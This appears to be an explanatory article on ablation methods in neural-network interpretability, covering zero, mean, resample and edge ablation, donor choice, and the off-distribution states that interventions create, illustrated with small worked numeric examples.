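# Zero, mean and resample ablation and the off-distribution problem in neural network lesions

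## What a network lesion is and what it is asked to show

A network lesion is a deliberate disruption of one part of an artificial neural network, made to see how the rest works without it. The usual method is ablation, in which a researcher overwrites the part's output while the network is running, so that it no longer carries its usual information, and compares the results with those of the intact network. The replacement value may be zero, an average, or a value taken from a run on another input. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the word "ablation" into the study of technical systems, where it meant removing individual components and observing how performance changed. Lesions have since become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a trained network's internal workings produce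 its outputs.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in a text or a picture as a list of numbers. It multiplies those numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function. The results go to the next stage, which does much the same. Training sets the weights by small adjustments over a very large number of examples, and they then stay fixed.

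An activation is a number, or a list of numbers (a vector), that the network computes internally while processing an input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. Ablation in the strict sense overwrites activations, but some researchers damage the weights instead. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set portions of a model's weights to zero and examined the text it produced.

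Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, made up of several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward layer, made up of many simple units called neurons. A component is a part of the network whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer.

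*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts communicate. Each token has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors that starts with the token's own vector. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying its current contents by a set of weights, which picks out some of the information there, and "writes" by adding a vector of its own. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. After the last layer, the network converts the stream's contents into a score for every possible next token.

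Attention heads move information from one token to another. In the phrase "the keys to the old cabinet are", for example, a head can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to where the model predicts the verb. The head computes a weight for each earlier token, combines what it reads from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Feed-forward layers then transform what the heads have added, working on each token's stream separately.

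Far more neurons use the residual stream than it has dimensions, which number in the hundreds in a small model and the tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway through a fifty-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and they all share it to reach about as many neurons in later layers. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component removes it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative, which frees the space. Silencing such a component would leave the old information in place for every later layer to read.

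### Why damage counts as evidence

The practice of lesioning networks comes from the study of brain damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked specific impairments to injuries in specific places in the nineteenth century. The method is appealing because it supports a causal claim. A region that becomes active during a task might only accompany another region's work, but if the ability disappears when the region is gone, the region was presumably needed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) makes the same case for transformers. Researchers used to explain a model's answer by which words an attention head gave weight to. Such patterns show only correlation, so to find out whether a head matters, one has to remove it and measure the change.

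One advantage of studying lesions in networks rather than patients is that a researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without the lesion, and then undo the lesion. Genon and colleagues point out that with patients nobody can be certain that the lesion alone caused the deficit, because a patient may have had small strokes or other impairments before the injury, and the brain reorganises itself afterwards.

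Researchers trust lesion results most when the damage is selective. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six language models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they selected the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to matter most, overwrote their activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and then tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains, and the pattern was similar when they used zeros or averages instead. After lesions to the language neurons, the models made errors of grammar but largely kept their ability to reason. Lesions to the physical-reasoning neurons led them to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, whereas general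 damage should have impaired both grammar and reasoning.

A second safeguard is to compare the lesion with many random ones. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for components that two mid-sized language models depended on when writing inventive stories, then ablated those components while the models answered factual questions. Ablating several of these components raised accuracy. To test whether any ablation might have this effect, they also ablated 200 components chosen at random, and the gains from the selected components were well outside the random range. They reported only the members of their top ten for which this was true, so the result applies to some creativity-linked components, not the whole set. Ablating an entire feed-forward layer also caused general damage, making the models much worse at predicting text,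 so they divided each layer into quarters and ablated one quarter at a time.

A selective deficit shows that a behaviour depended on the damaged part under the conditions of the test, but it leaves open what the part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the lesion method to a machine that engineers understand completely, the processor chip of an early video game console. Working in simulation, they removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped exactly one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one game happened to need at that point, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors"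 or "Space Invaders transistors", as the usual reasoning would suggest.

The absence of a deficit is no more reliable as evidence. Kadem and Zheng note that if two components do the same job, removing either one may change little, while removing both does great harm. Similarly, Roll and colleagues found that lesions to a single layer produced a wide range of language faults in models with about one billion weights but no detectable faults in a model with seven billion, where they had to damage several layers at once.

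### Conflicting reports

Here, a report is an output in which a system answers a question about its inputs or its own states, such as "there is a red cup in the picture" or "I am fairly sure of that". The reporting system is the machinery in the network that produces these answers. In a language model it need not be a separate region, since any component that writes to the residual stream may contribute to the next word.

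Suppose an AI system can respond to a picture by describing it in words or by selecting the matching object from a row of candidates. When the system is intact, the two responses agree. A researcher then ablates some components and shows the system a picture of a cup. The system writes that the picture is empty but selects the cup. The lesion may have cut communication between two parts of the system, or it may have impaired one of the reporting systems.

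If the lesion causes a clean disconnection, both parts still work normally but have lost contact with each other. The part that controls the selection has the information about the cup and uses it correctly. The part that produces the words never receives that information, but it answers correctly about what it does receive. If the lesion causes generic degradation, the system is still connected but works less well, and it gives wrong answers often enough that two of them will sometimes disagree. Contradictory reports are expected in both cases, so a contradiction alone cannot show which one occurred.

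*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an experiment on an artificial agent with a built-in self-model, a component that summarises the agent's internal state. The experimenters chose versions of the agent that could perform the task without the self-model, then replaced the self-model's output with zeros and examined the effect on the agent's confidence judgements.

A damaged network readily produces text that looks like a neurological syndrome, whatever has gone wrong inside it, so the resemblance is weak grounds for diagnosing such cases. Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 outputs from five small lesioned language models against a checklist of symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Every symptom they scored turned up somewhere, including endless repetition, jargon and drift away from the topic. But the proportions were largely unlike those in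 human patients, even where a lesion seemed at first to match a clinical type.

### What hangs on the answer

The difference bears on whether an AI system, if it were conscious at all, would have one unified consciousness. Human experience is ordinarily unified. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone on a wet park bench who sees the trees, feels the damp and remembers when the trees were smaller, all in a single experience. He sees no reason to expect the same of machines. According to global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a shared workspace that many processes can use. The human brain seems to have one such workspace, but an engineer could build a system with several separate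 or partly overlapping ones.

The idea that a cut might divide a mind comes from split-brain surgery, which treats severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who said after the operation that she felt nothing in her left hand, but could show with her left thumb where an examiner had touched that hand. Whether such a patient has one consciousness or two remains open. In *Split-Brain* (2020), a joint review by twelve researchers, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to decide.

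A clean disconnection in an AI system would raise the same question of whether there is one subject or two. Generic degradation would not, because it makes a system unreliable without dividing it. The answer also need not be one or two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number of conscious subjects in a system may not be a determinate whole number.

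None of this depends on current AI systems being conscious. Reports are behaviour, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot establish whether the experiences it seems to express are genuine. The problem is worse for language models, because they are trained largely to reproduce what people say. Their signs of pain come from copying, which nobody thinks is true of an animal's. Whether two parts of a system have stopped exchanging information is a question about its workings, and researchers can investigate it even if the system has no experiences.

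### The howling radio

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a recorded interview from 2006, the psychologist Gregory used a radio to explain the main difficulty with lesions. Removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't show that the part was a howl suppressor. The removal leaves a different machine, in which every other part works differently because its surroundings have changed, and the howl comes from that machine as a whole.

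An ablation may produce disjointed reports because it disrupts the components that remain. When a researcher overwrites the output of one attention head, every later component that reads from the residual stream receives a sum containing the replacement value, and that sum may be unlike anything that occurred in training. The resulting nonsense might reflect the loss of the head's information or the strangeness of the replacement value. Roll and colleagues accept that their own lesions carry this risk, so they treat the pattern of faults after a lesion as the result of a "controlled stress test" and not as a record of what the damaged component normally does.

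## Zero, mean, resample and other replacement values

Every ablation requires choosing where in the network to intervene and what value to put there. Either choice can determine whether the remaining parts keep working or malfunction. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) divides the procedure into six choices, including which tokens to intervene at and whether to ablate the parts under study or everything except them. It compares seven earlier studies of transformers and finds that no two used the same procedure. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such experiments, reports that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of rival methods for finding the parts behind a behaviour.

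### The replacement value

Let M(x) be the network's output on an input x, and A(x) the output of the component to be ablated. M(x, a) is the network's output on x when a researcher overwrites the component's output with a value a. As Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, every earlier component runs as usual, a replaces A(x), and every later component computes its output from whatever it now receives. If a equals A(x), then M(x, a) equals M(x).

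In the table, X and X′ are inputs drawn independently from a reference set, E[ ] is an average over that set, and L measures how far one output is from another.

| Ablation | Output of the ablated network |
|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) |
| Mean | M(x, E[A(X′)]) |
| Resample | M(x, A(X′)), where X′ is the donor input |
| Gaussian noise | M(x, A(x) + ε), where ε is random noise that averages zero |
| Counterfactual | M(x, A(π(x))), where π(x) is an edited copy of x |
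| Optimal | M(x, c), where c is the constant that makes E[L(M(X, c), M(X))] smallest |

Zero ablation needs no reference set and is the easiest to carry out. A common method, described in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), is to multiply each component's output by a gate of 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it.

Mean and resample ablation both depend on the reference set, but a mean has to be computed only once, while resampling needs many donor inputs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) resampled the layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 15 donors for each prompt. The ablation worked on average, but its effect varied considerably between donors, so a single donor would have been unreliable.

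Researchers use two versions of Gaussian noise ablation. The formula in the table adds noise directly to the component's output. McGrath and colleagues instead define it as the component's output on a noisy input, A(x + ε). Li and Janson describe a factual recall experiment of this second kind, which added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower". The noise had a standard deviation three times the normal spread of the values in those vectors.

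Counterfactual ablation also takes its replacement values from another input, but that input is an edited copy of the current one. One of Li and Janson's prompts is "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which the model has to continue with a plausible year. The edited copy changes 1889 to 1801, so that any later year is plausible, and keeps every other word in the same position. Such pairs are hard to construct for many tasks. If the edit inserts "not" into a sentence about Paris being a city, every later word shifts by one position, and the activation for "a" replaces the activation for "city". Terminology also varies, and Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for replacement with values from edited inputs like these.

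No formula gives the constant c for optimal ablation, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust c in small steps to reduce the harm the ablation does. This is similar to how training adjusts weights, but here the network's weights stay fixed.

### A component that outputs 9 or 11

A small example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a component outputs 9 or 11 with equal probability, and a later component, the reader, subtracts 10 from whatever it receives. In the intact network, the reader outputs −1 or 1. The damage from an ablation is the squared difference between the reader's outputs with and without the ablation, averaged over many inputs.

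Under zero ablation the reader receives 0 and outputs −10. That is 9 away from −1 and 11 away from 1, so the squared errors are 81 and 121 and the expected error is 101. Under mean ablation the reader receives 10 and outputs 0, which is always off by 1, so the expected error is 1. Under resample ablation the reader receives 9 or 11 at random from the donor. Half the time this matches the original value and the error is 0. Otherwise the output is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the expected error is 2.

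All three ablations remove the same information, because the replacement value doesn't depend on whether the component had output 9 or 11, but the damage they cause varies a hundredfold.

The reason is easier to see if we split the activation in two, as *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) does: A(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the component's average output and δ(x) is the current output's deviation from it. Here μ is 10 and δ is either −1 or 1. Mean ablation removes δ and keeps μ. Zero ablation removes both, and the loss of the constant 10 accounts for 100 of the 101 units of error, because the reader's subtraction was suited to a component that always supplies about 10. Resampling keeps μ but replaces the current δ with the donor's, so the variation adds to the error twice, once because the right value is missing and once because a random one has replaced it.

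Zero and mean ablation should agree when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports results consistent with this. The study ablated the 1% of units in each of seven language models that responded most strongly to a rule of grammar, once with zeros and once with an average taken over grammatical sentences. In the five models whose average activations were nearly zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher across the rules. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541, so agreement in one model doesn't guarantee agreement in another. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found close agreement in one case. Ablating the same five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 with zeros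 and by 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than the spread between samples of the test questions.

The constant part can also carry something the network uses. Miller and colleagues discuss a tiny transformer, compiled from a program instead of trained, that calculates at each character what proportion of the text so far consists of the letter x. One of its attention heads needs each character's position for this calculation and gets it through a direct connection from the input. Resampling the connection does no damage because the positions are the same for every text, while zero ablation erases them and breaks the calculation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had tested three search algorithms on this transformer and included the connection in the official answer that the algorithms should find. All three missed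 part of that answer. Miller and colleagues pointed out that the algorithms used resampling, or approximations to it, whereas the official answer was based on zero ablation. Once they used resampling to define the answer as well, and had every algorithm test individual connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

Neither answer is wrong, since each method tests for a different kind of dependence. If every sentence in the reference set ends just before a person's name, every activation may carry the information that a name comes next. Mean and resample ablation leave that information in place and remove only the information about which name it is. Zero ablation removes both. With a reference set of varied text, mean and resample ablation would also remove the information that a name comes next, because it would vary between inputs.

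Park and colleagues chose zero ablation because a suitable average was hard to define for the models they studied, which write long solutions to mathematics problems that vary greatly in length and content. In a pilot test, they applied mean ablation to two sets of five heads that they expected to differ in importance for reasoning. Ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test did not distinguish between them. They treat their zero-ablation results as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is completely silenced, not as a faithful measure of what the heads contribute.

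### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean ablation and resample ablation both draw on the component's usual outputs, but McGrath and colleagues stress that the two are quite different. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the network once with that average, which gives M(x, E[A(X′)]). Resample ablation runs the network separately for each donor and then averages the results, which gives E[M(x, A(X′))].

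For the reader that subtracts 10, averaging before or after the subtraction gives the same output. The donors lead it to output −1 or 1, which average 0, the same as its output under mean ablation. Resampling has an expected error of 2 because each run is scored before averaging. A researcher who averaged the outputs before scoring them would get an error of 1, the same as under mean ablation.

The order matters more if the reader does something other than add and subtract. Suppose it measures how far the incoming number is from 10. The values 9 and 11 both lead to an output of 1, so the difference between them has no effect. Resampling correctly gives an expected error of 0. Mean ablation supplies 10, a number the component never outputs, and the reader's output falls to 0, an error of 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant when the error is squared and everything after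 the component is linear (it only scales and adds), as with the reader that subtracts 10. Most of a neural network is far from linear, and there the mean can be arbitrarily bad.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of what a network does, gives a different argument for resampling. Zero and mean ablation hold a component's output constant, which may disrupt the network less than a varying signal that is wrong. The appendix gives the hypothetical example of a network trained with dropout, which switches off parts at random during training. The network normally relies on two modules, but if the second outputs zeros, a third takes over and does nearly as well. Zero ablation of the second module therefore activates the backup and does little damage, so the module appears to do nothing. Resampling keeps the second module active but makes its output wrong, so the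 backup stays off and performance drops sharply.

Resampling is the better test of whether the network was using the module. But the sharp drop it causes includes the harm done by a misleading signal, so a researcher who wants to know how the network performs without the module would learn more by silencing it.

### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value R is statistically independent of the current input X. The ablated output is then M(X, R), where R may be a constant or a random value. If R depends on X, the ablation is partial. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, while Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are partial.

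The size of the error a partial ablation causes is a poor guide to how much information it removes. Take the component that outputs 9 or 11, and suppose the edited copy of each input always swaps the two values, so that the reader receives 11 in place of 9 and 9 in place of 11. The reader's output is off by 2 every time, so the expected squared error is 4, twice the figure for resampling. But the component still transmits everything it did before, and any part of the network that flipped the sign of the reader's output would recover the original exactly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also leaves the two values easy to tell apart, but its expected squared error is only 0.01.

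The edited prompt about the conflict still concerns a conflict and still begins in the nineteenth century, so the replacement value fits with what other components are computing. Researchers favour partial ablation mainly for this fit, but the fit also makes the ablation partial, because the replacement can contain information about the current input. This would be a serious weakness in testing a claim that two parts of a system are disconnected, since an altered copy of one part's output may still affect the other.

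A total ablation is total only for the ablated component, and another component may carry the same information by a different route. An ablation can also be partial by accident. Li and Janson calculated a separate mean for each position in the prompt, and their prompts varied in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would have been that prompt's own activation, which would have identified the prompt. They avoided this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

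### Components, tokens, directions and weights

Researchers usually intervene on a component's output, so that the replacement reaches every later part of the network that uses it. In GPT-2, each attention layer places the outputs of its heads side by side in one list, then multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream. To ablate one head, a researcher has to overwrite its section of the list before this multiplication. It is easy to overwrite the same section afterwards by mistake, when it contains a blend of all the heads.

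Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effects in the smallest version of GPT-2. The model was given made-up sequences of four words followed by the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zero-ablated each of the 144 heads in turn, once before the projection and once after it. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the five heads that appeared most important by one method were all different from the five by the other.

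Li and Janson also intervene before the projection, for an additional reason. Each head can write only certain kinds of vectors to the residual stream, so an optimal constant chosen after the projection might include patterns that the head cannot produce.

A transformer computes an activation for every token, so an ablation must also specify positions in the text. A researcher may ablate a head at every position or only one, and may use the same constant throughout or a different one at each position. Li and Janson do not ablate the first position, which holds a padding token. Heads often read from this token when nothing else in the text is relevant. Li and Janson regard it as part of the network's structure because it is the same for every input.

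An intervention can also target less than a whole component. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions, and a piece of information, such as whether a noun is plural, may lie along one direction. To ablate that direction, a researcher changes how far the activation extends along it and leaves the rest untouched. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activation is A(x) − (A(x)·v)v + mv, where A(x)·v is the original extent along v and m is its replacement. Setting m to 0 gives zero ablation, setting it to the average of A(X′)·v gives mean ablation, and setting it to the value from a donor gives resample ablation. For example, if the activation is (3, 4), v is the first axis and the average activation is (2, 1), zero ablation produces (0, 4) and mean ablation produces (2, 4).

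Ablating weights rather than activations, as Roll and colleagues did to produce their aphasia-like text, changes the network itself, so it affects every input and every token until someone restores the original weights. Setting all of a head's output weights to zero has the same effect as zero ablation of the head throughout the text, apart from any constant that the layer adds. Setting only some of its weights to zero instead distorts the signal and may remove only part of the information flowing through the component. For example, if a component computes 2p + 3q from two inputs and the weight 2 becomes 0, it still outputs 3q, which depends on the current input.

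Overwriting a head's output and changing its weights also have different effects in looped models, which pass the text through the same layers several times. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes mean ablations that overwrite a head's output on one pass and leave its other passes intact. Changing the head's weights would affect every pass.

### Cutting a single route

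Edge ablation changes what one component passes to another, while all other components that receive its output still get the original. This lets a researcher disconnect two parts of a system without damaging either. Ablating the whole component would affect too much. In the earlier case of a system that can describe a cup in words or select it from a row, overwriting a component that carries information about the cup would remove that information from both tasks.

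The components of a transformer all share the residual stream, so there is no separate connection between two components to cut. Overwriting the stream would change the input to everything downstream. But because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate what it would have contained if one component's contribution were different, and give that version to only one later component.

Suppose that component A outputs 9 or 11, everything else in the stream adds up to 5, and components B and C both read the total. Normally both receive 14 or 16. To cut the route from A to B with mean ablation, the researcher subtracts A's actual output from the total that B receives and adds A's mean output, 10. B now always receives 15, and C still receives 14 or 16. In general, if S(x) is the total in the stream and a is the replacement value, B's input becomes S(x) − A(x) + a, and every other reader's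 input remains S(x). *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a way to build this into the network by replacing the running total with a list of all earlier outputs, so that each reader can have its own selection.

The method treats each connection as a separate item. Li and Janson count 32,491 connections in the smallest GPT-2, which has only 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. The count is high partly because each head reads the stream three times, twice to work out which tokens to attend to and once to collect what it will pass on, and a researcher can cut each of these inputs separately. Conmy and colleagues automated the search by removing connections one at a time and keeping those that made a difference. They kept 68 for the task of continuing a range of years.

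An edge ablation from A to B cuts only the direct route. If C passes on to B some of what it received from A, that information still reaches B. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses a related technique, path patching, to separate direct effects from indirect ones. It changes the sender's output while holding all the other attention heads at their original values, so the change can't reach the receiver through another head. Fully disconnecting A from B requires cutting every indirect route as well as the direct one.

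Edge ablation also somewhat changes how B handles the rest of the stream. Before a component reads from the stream, the network rescales the stream's vector to a standard length. If the replacement is much larger than the original contribution, the rescaling shrinks everything else that B receives.

Ablating connections and ablating components can lead to different conclusions about the same network. *Interpretability in the Wild* proposed that a set of attention heads enables GPT-2 to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. When all the other heads were mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the figure was substantially higher. When they limited the ablation to the token positions specified in the original proposal,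 the median was well over 100%, which means that the supposedly irrelevant connections had been reducing the preference. Miller and colleagues recommend testing claims about connections by ablating connections.

### Shared and separate donors

When a researcher resamples several parts at once, the replacement values can come from one donor input or several. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix considers a network in which two unimportant parts feed one later component and two others feed another. All four parts could share a donor, each pair could have its own, or each part could have its own. The appendix describes all three options as reasonable experiments that test slightly different claims. Using more donors tests a stronger claim, that the values can be mixed more freely without affecting the result.

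In a variation on the earlier example, suppose two components always output the same number, 9 or 11, and a reader subtracts one from the other, so it always outputs 0 in the intact network. If both components take their replacement values from one donor, the values still match and there is no error. If they have separate donors, the values differ half the time, the reader then outputs −2 or 2, and the expected squared error is 2. Separate donors cause this error because the reader depends on the two numbers being equal, not on whether they are 9 or 11.

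The appendix gives two reasons for not choosing a separate donor for every part. First, "every part" has no fixed meaning, since the same calculation can be written with more or fewer parts, and each version would lead to a different experiment. Second, the values reaching a component need to keep at least some of their usual relations to one another, although the appendix expresses uncertainty about which relations matter. By default, it uses a single donor for all the unimportant parts that feed the same component, and different donors for parts that feed different components.

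In research on conflicting reports, the choice of donors could create the conflict being studied. Suppose a system is looking at a cup, and a researcher resamples several components that carry visual information. If the components share a donor picture of a dog, the system may describe a dog, which would be wrong but coherent. If one component's donor is a picture of a dog and another's is a picture of a tree, the system may describe a dog in one answer and a tree in the next, even though all its internal connections are intact.

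## What it means for an internal state to be off distribution

An internal state is off distribution if ordinary inputs do not produce it. Training adjusts a network's weights using only the states that training inputs produce, so it does little to determine how the network behaves in other states. Any ablation can create such a state because it combines a replacement value with activations from the current input.

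A state can be off distribution in three senses. First, a component may output a value that it never outputs on an ordinary input. If a component outputs only 9 or 11, with a mean of 10, then both 0 and 10 are such values. Second, each component may output an ordinary value, but the values may never occur together on an ordinary input. If two components always output the same number, then a 9 from one and an 11 from the other are such a combination. Third, the unusual value or combination may cause later components to compute something that they never compute on ordinary inputs, although they may not respond to whatever is unusual.

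An unusual value is one that is rare in a component's marginal distribution, which is how often each of its values occurs regardless of the other components. An unusual combination is one that is rare in the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. Suppose two components each output 9 half the time and 11 the other half. If they always match, only the combinations (9, 9) and (11, 11) occur, but if they are independent, (9, 11) and (11, 9) occur too. The marginal distributions are the same in both cases, while the joint distributions differ.

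Whether an internal state is off distribution depends on the reference set of inputs. A state that never occurs on a set of short grammar prompts may be common on other text. A network's exact state on a new sentence almost never matches an earlier one, so researchers check whether it falls inside or near the region covered by the states from a sample of inputs.

### Two components on a circle

Suppose that, for each input, components A and B output the same point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. The angle θ depends on the input, and all angles are equally likely. This point might represent the direction of a sound, and B might supply the system's verbal reports.

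Zero ablation of A replaces its output with (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which A does not output for any input. Mean ablation does the same, because points on opposite sides of the circle cancel out in the average.

Resampling replaces A's output with (cos φ, sin φ), where φ is the donor input's angle. This point lies on the circle, and A's marginal distribution stays the same if the donors come from the same set as the inputs. But A's output no longer matches B's. The squared distance between the two outputs is 2 − 2cos(θ − φ), which is 0 when the angles are equal. For unrelated angles the cosine averages zero, so the expected squared distance is 2.

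| Ablation | Distance of A's output from the circle | Expected squared distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation of A | 1 | 1 |
| Mean ablation of A | 1 | 1 |
| Resampling of A | 0 | 2 |
| Resampling of A and B from one donor | 0 | 0 |

The network could also contain a mismatch detector, a unit that activates only when the squared distance between A and B exceeds 1.5. It never activates in the intact network, or under zero or mean ablation, where the squared distance is always 1. Resampling activates it whenever the two angles are more than about 75 degrees apart, which happens with 58% of donors. If the threshold were 0.5, zero and mean ablation would activate the detector on every input and resampling on 77% of them. No replacement value is safest in general, because the outcome depends on what later components compute.

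The detector is a hidden pathway, a unit or circuit that is silent on all natural inputs and becomes active under an intervention. If its output reaches the reporting system, that system may produce confused answers that it would never give when intact. In Li and Janson's terms, this harm would be spoofing (inserting false or inconsistent information) rather than deletion (removing information).

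Even a matched pair from one donor may conflict with everything else the network has computed about the current input.

A real disconnection would also produce unusual combinations. If A and B match only because one receives information from the other, they will stop matching once the connection is cut. In a clean disconnection, each part keeps its ordinary marginal distribution and only the combinations change. Unusual combinations therefore do not prove that an experiment has gone wrong. The sign of a problem is new activity in components that receive both values.

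### When swapped values leave the natural region

Resampling part of an activation often creates an unusual combination, even if the parts are only loosely related. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved this for coordinate patching, which replaces some of an activation's numbers with the corresponding numbers from another natural state.

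Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and its natural states fill a disc of radius r. One natural state lies at the right-hand edge of the disc and another at the top. If a researcher combines the first number from the right-hand state with the second number from the top state, the result lies r to the right of the centre and r above it. Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% further than the edge of the disc.

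Most swaps are less extreme. If the natural states fill the disc evenly, only about 9% of random swaps land outside it. If the states lie only on the rim, as in the circle example, almost every swap leaves the natural region.

A more general theorem in the paper shows that no swap can leave a set of states exactly when the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A researcher can build any such combination by copying in one coordinate at a time from natural states that have the needed values. If no swap can leave the set, the finished combination must belong to it.

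The only convex regions (those without holes or dents) that meet this condition are boxes whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, a square that meets it no longer does when rotated by 45 degrees.

Resampling a component is therefore guaranteed to stay within the natural region only if the component's values can occur alongside any state of the rest of the network. Components that carry related information do not meet this condition, and those are often the ones a researcher wants to separate. The theorem also covers only which states are possible, not how likely they are, so resampling can stay within the region and still make a one-in-a-million combination common.

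Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common interventions move the activations of language models with seven or eight billion weights. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with an approximate reconstruction built from learned patterns. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in an activation carry a particular variable, then swaps in a donor's values along those directions.

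To compare natural with altered activations, they used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three interventions, this distance was greater than the baseline between sets of natural activations. They stress that such divergence does not by itself make a method invalid. The measurements did not include zero or mean ablation, so they are evidence that interventions readily push activations out of the natural region, but they don't show how far an ablation pushes them.

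### Harmless divergence

An unusual state can be harmless. If a downstream component only adds two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may produce a pair that never occurs naturally, but the sum is the same. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space. If ψ is everything the network computes after the intervention, a change v belongs to the null-space when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x. A component that uses only the sign of a number also gives the same result when 2 replaces 5, even if 2 never occurs alongside the rest of the current state.

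Whether a change is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. If a change alters what happens in a layer but not the network's final answer, it is harmless to a claim about which answers the network gives, but not to a claim about how that layer works. A claim that two parts have been cleanly disconnected is about the internal workings of both, so unchanged answers are not enough to support it.

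### The right answer through a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes that appear only in other contexts. Their main example is a small network that receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and passes them to three units. Each unit outputs the result of its formula if that is positive, and 0 otherwise:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
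- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network's answer is class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, a researcher averages the states of each class, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
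|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

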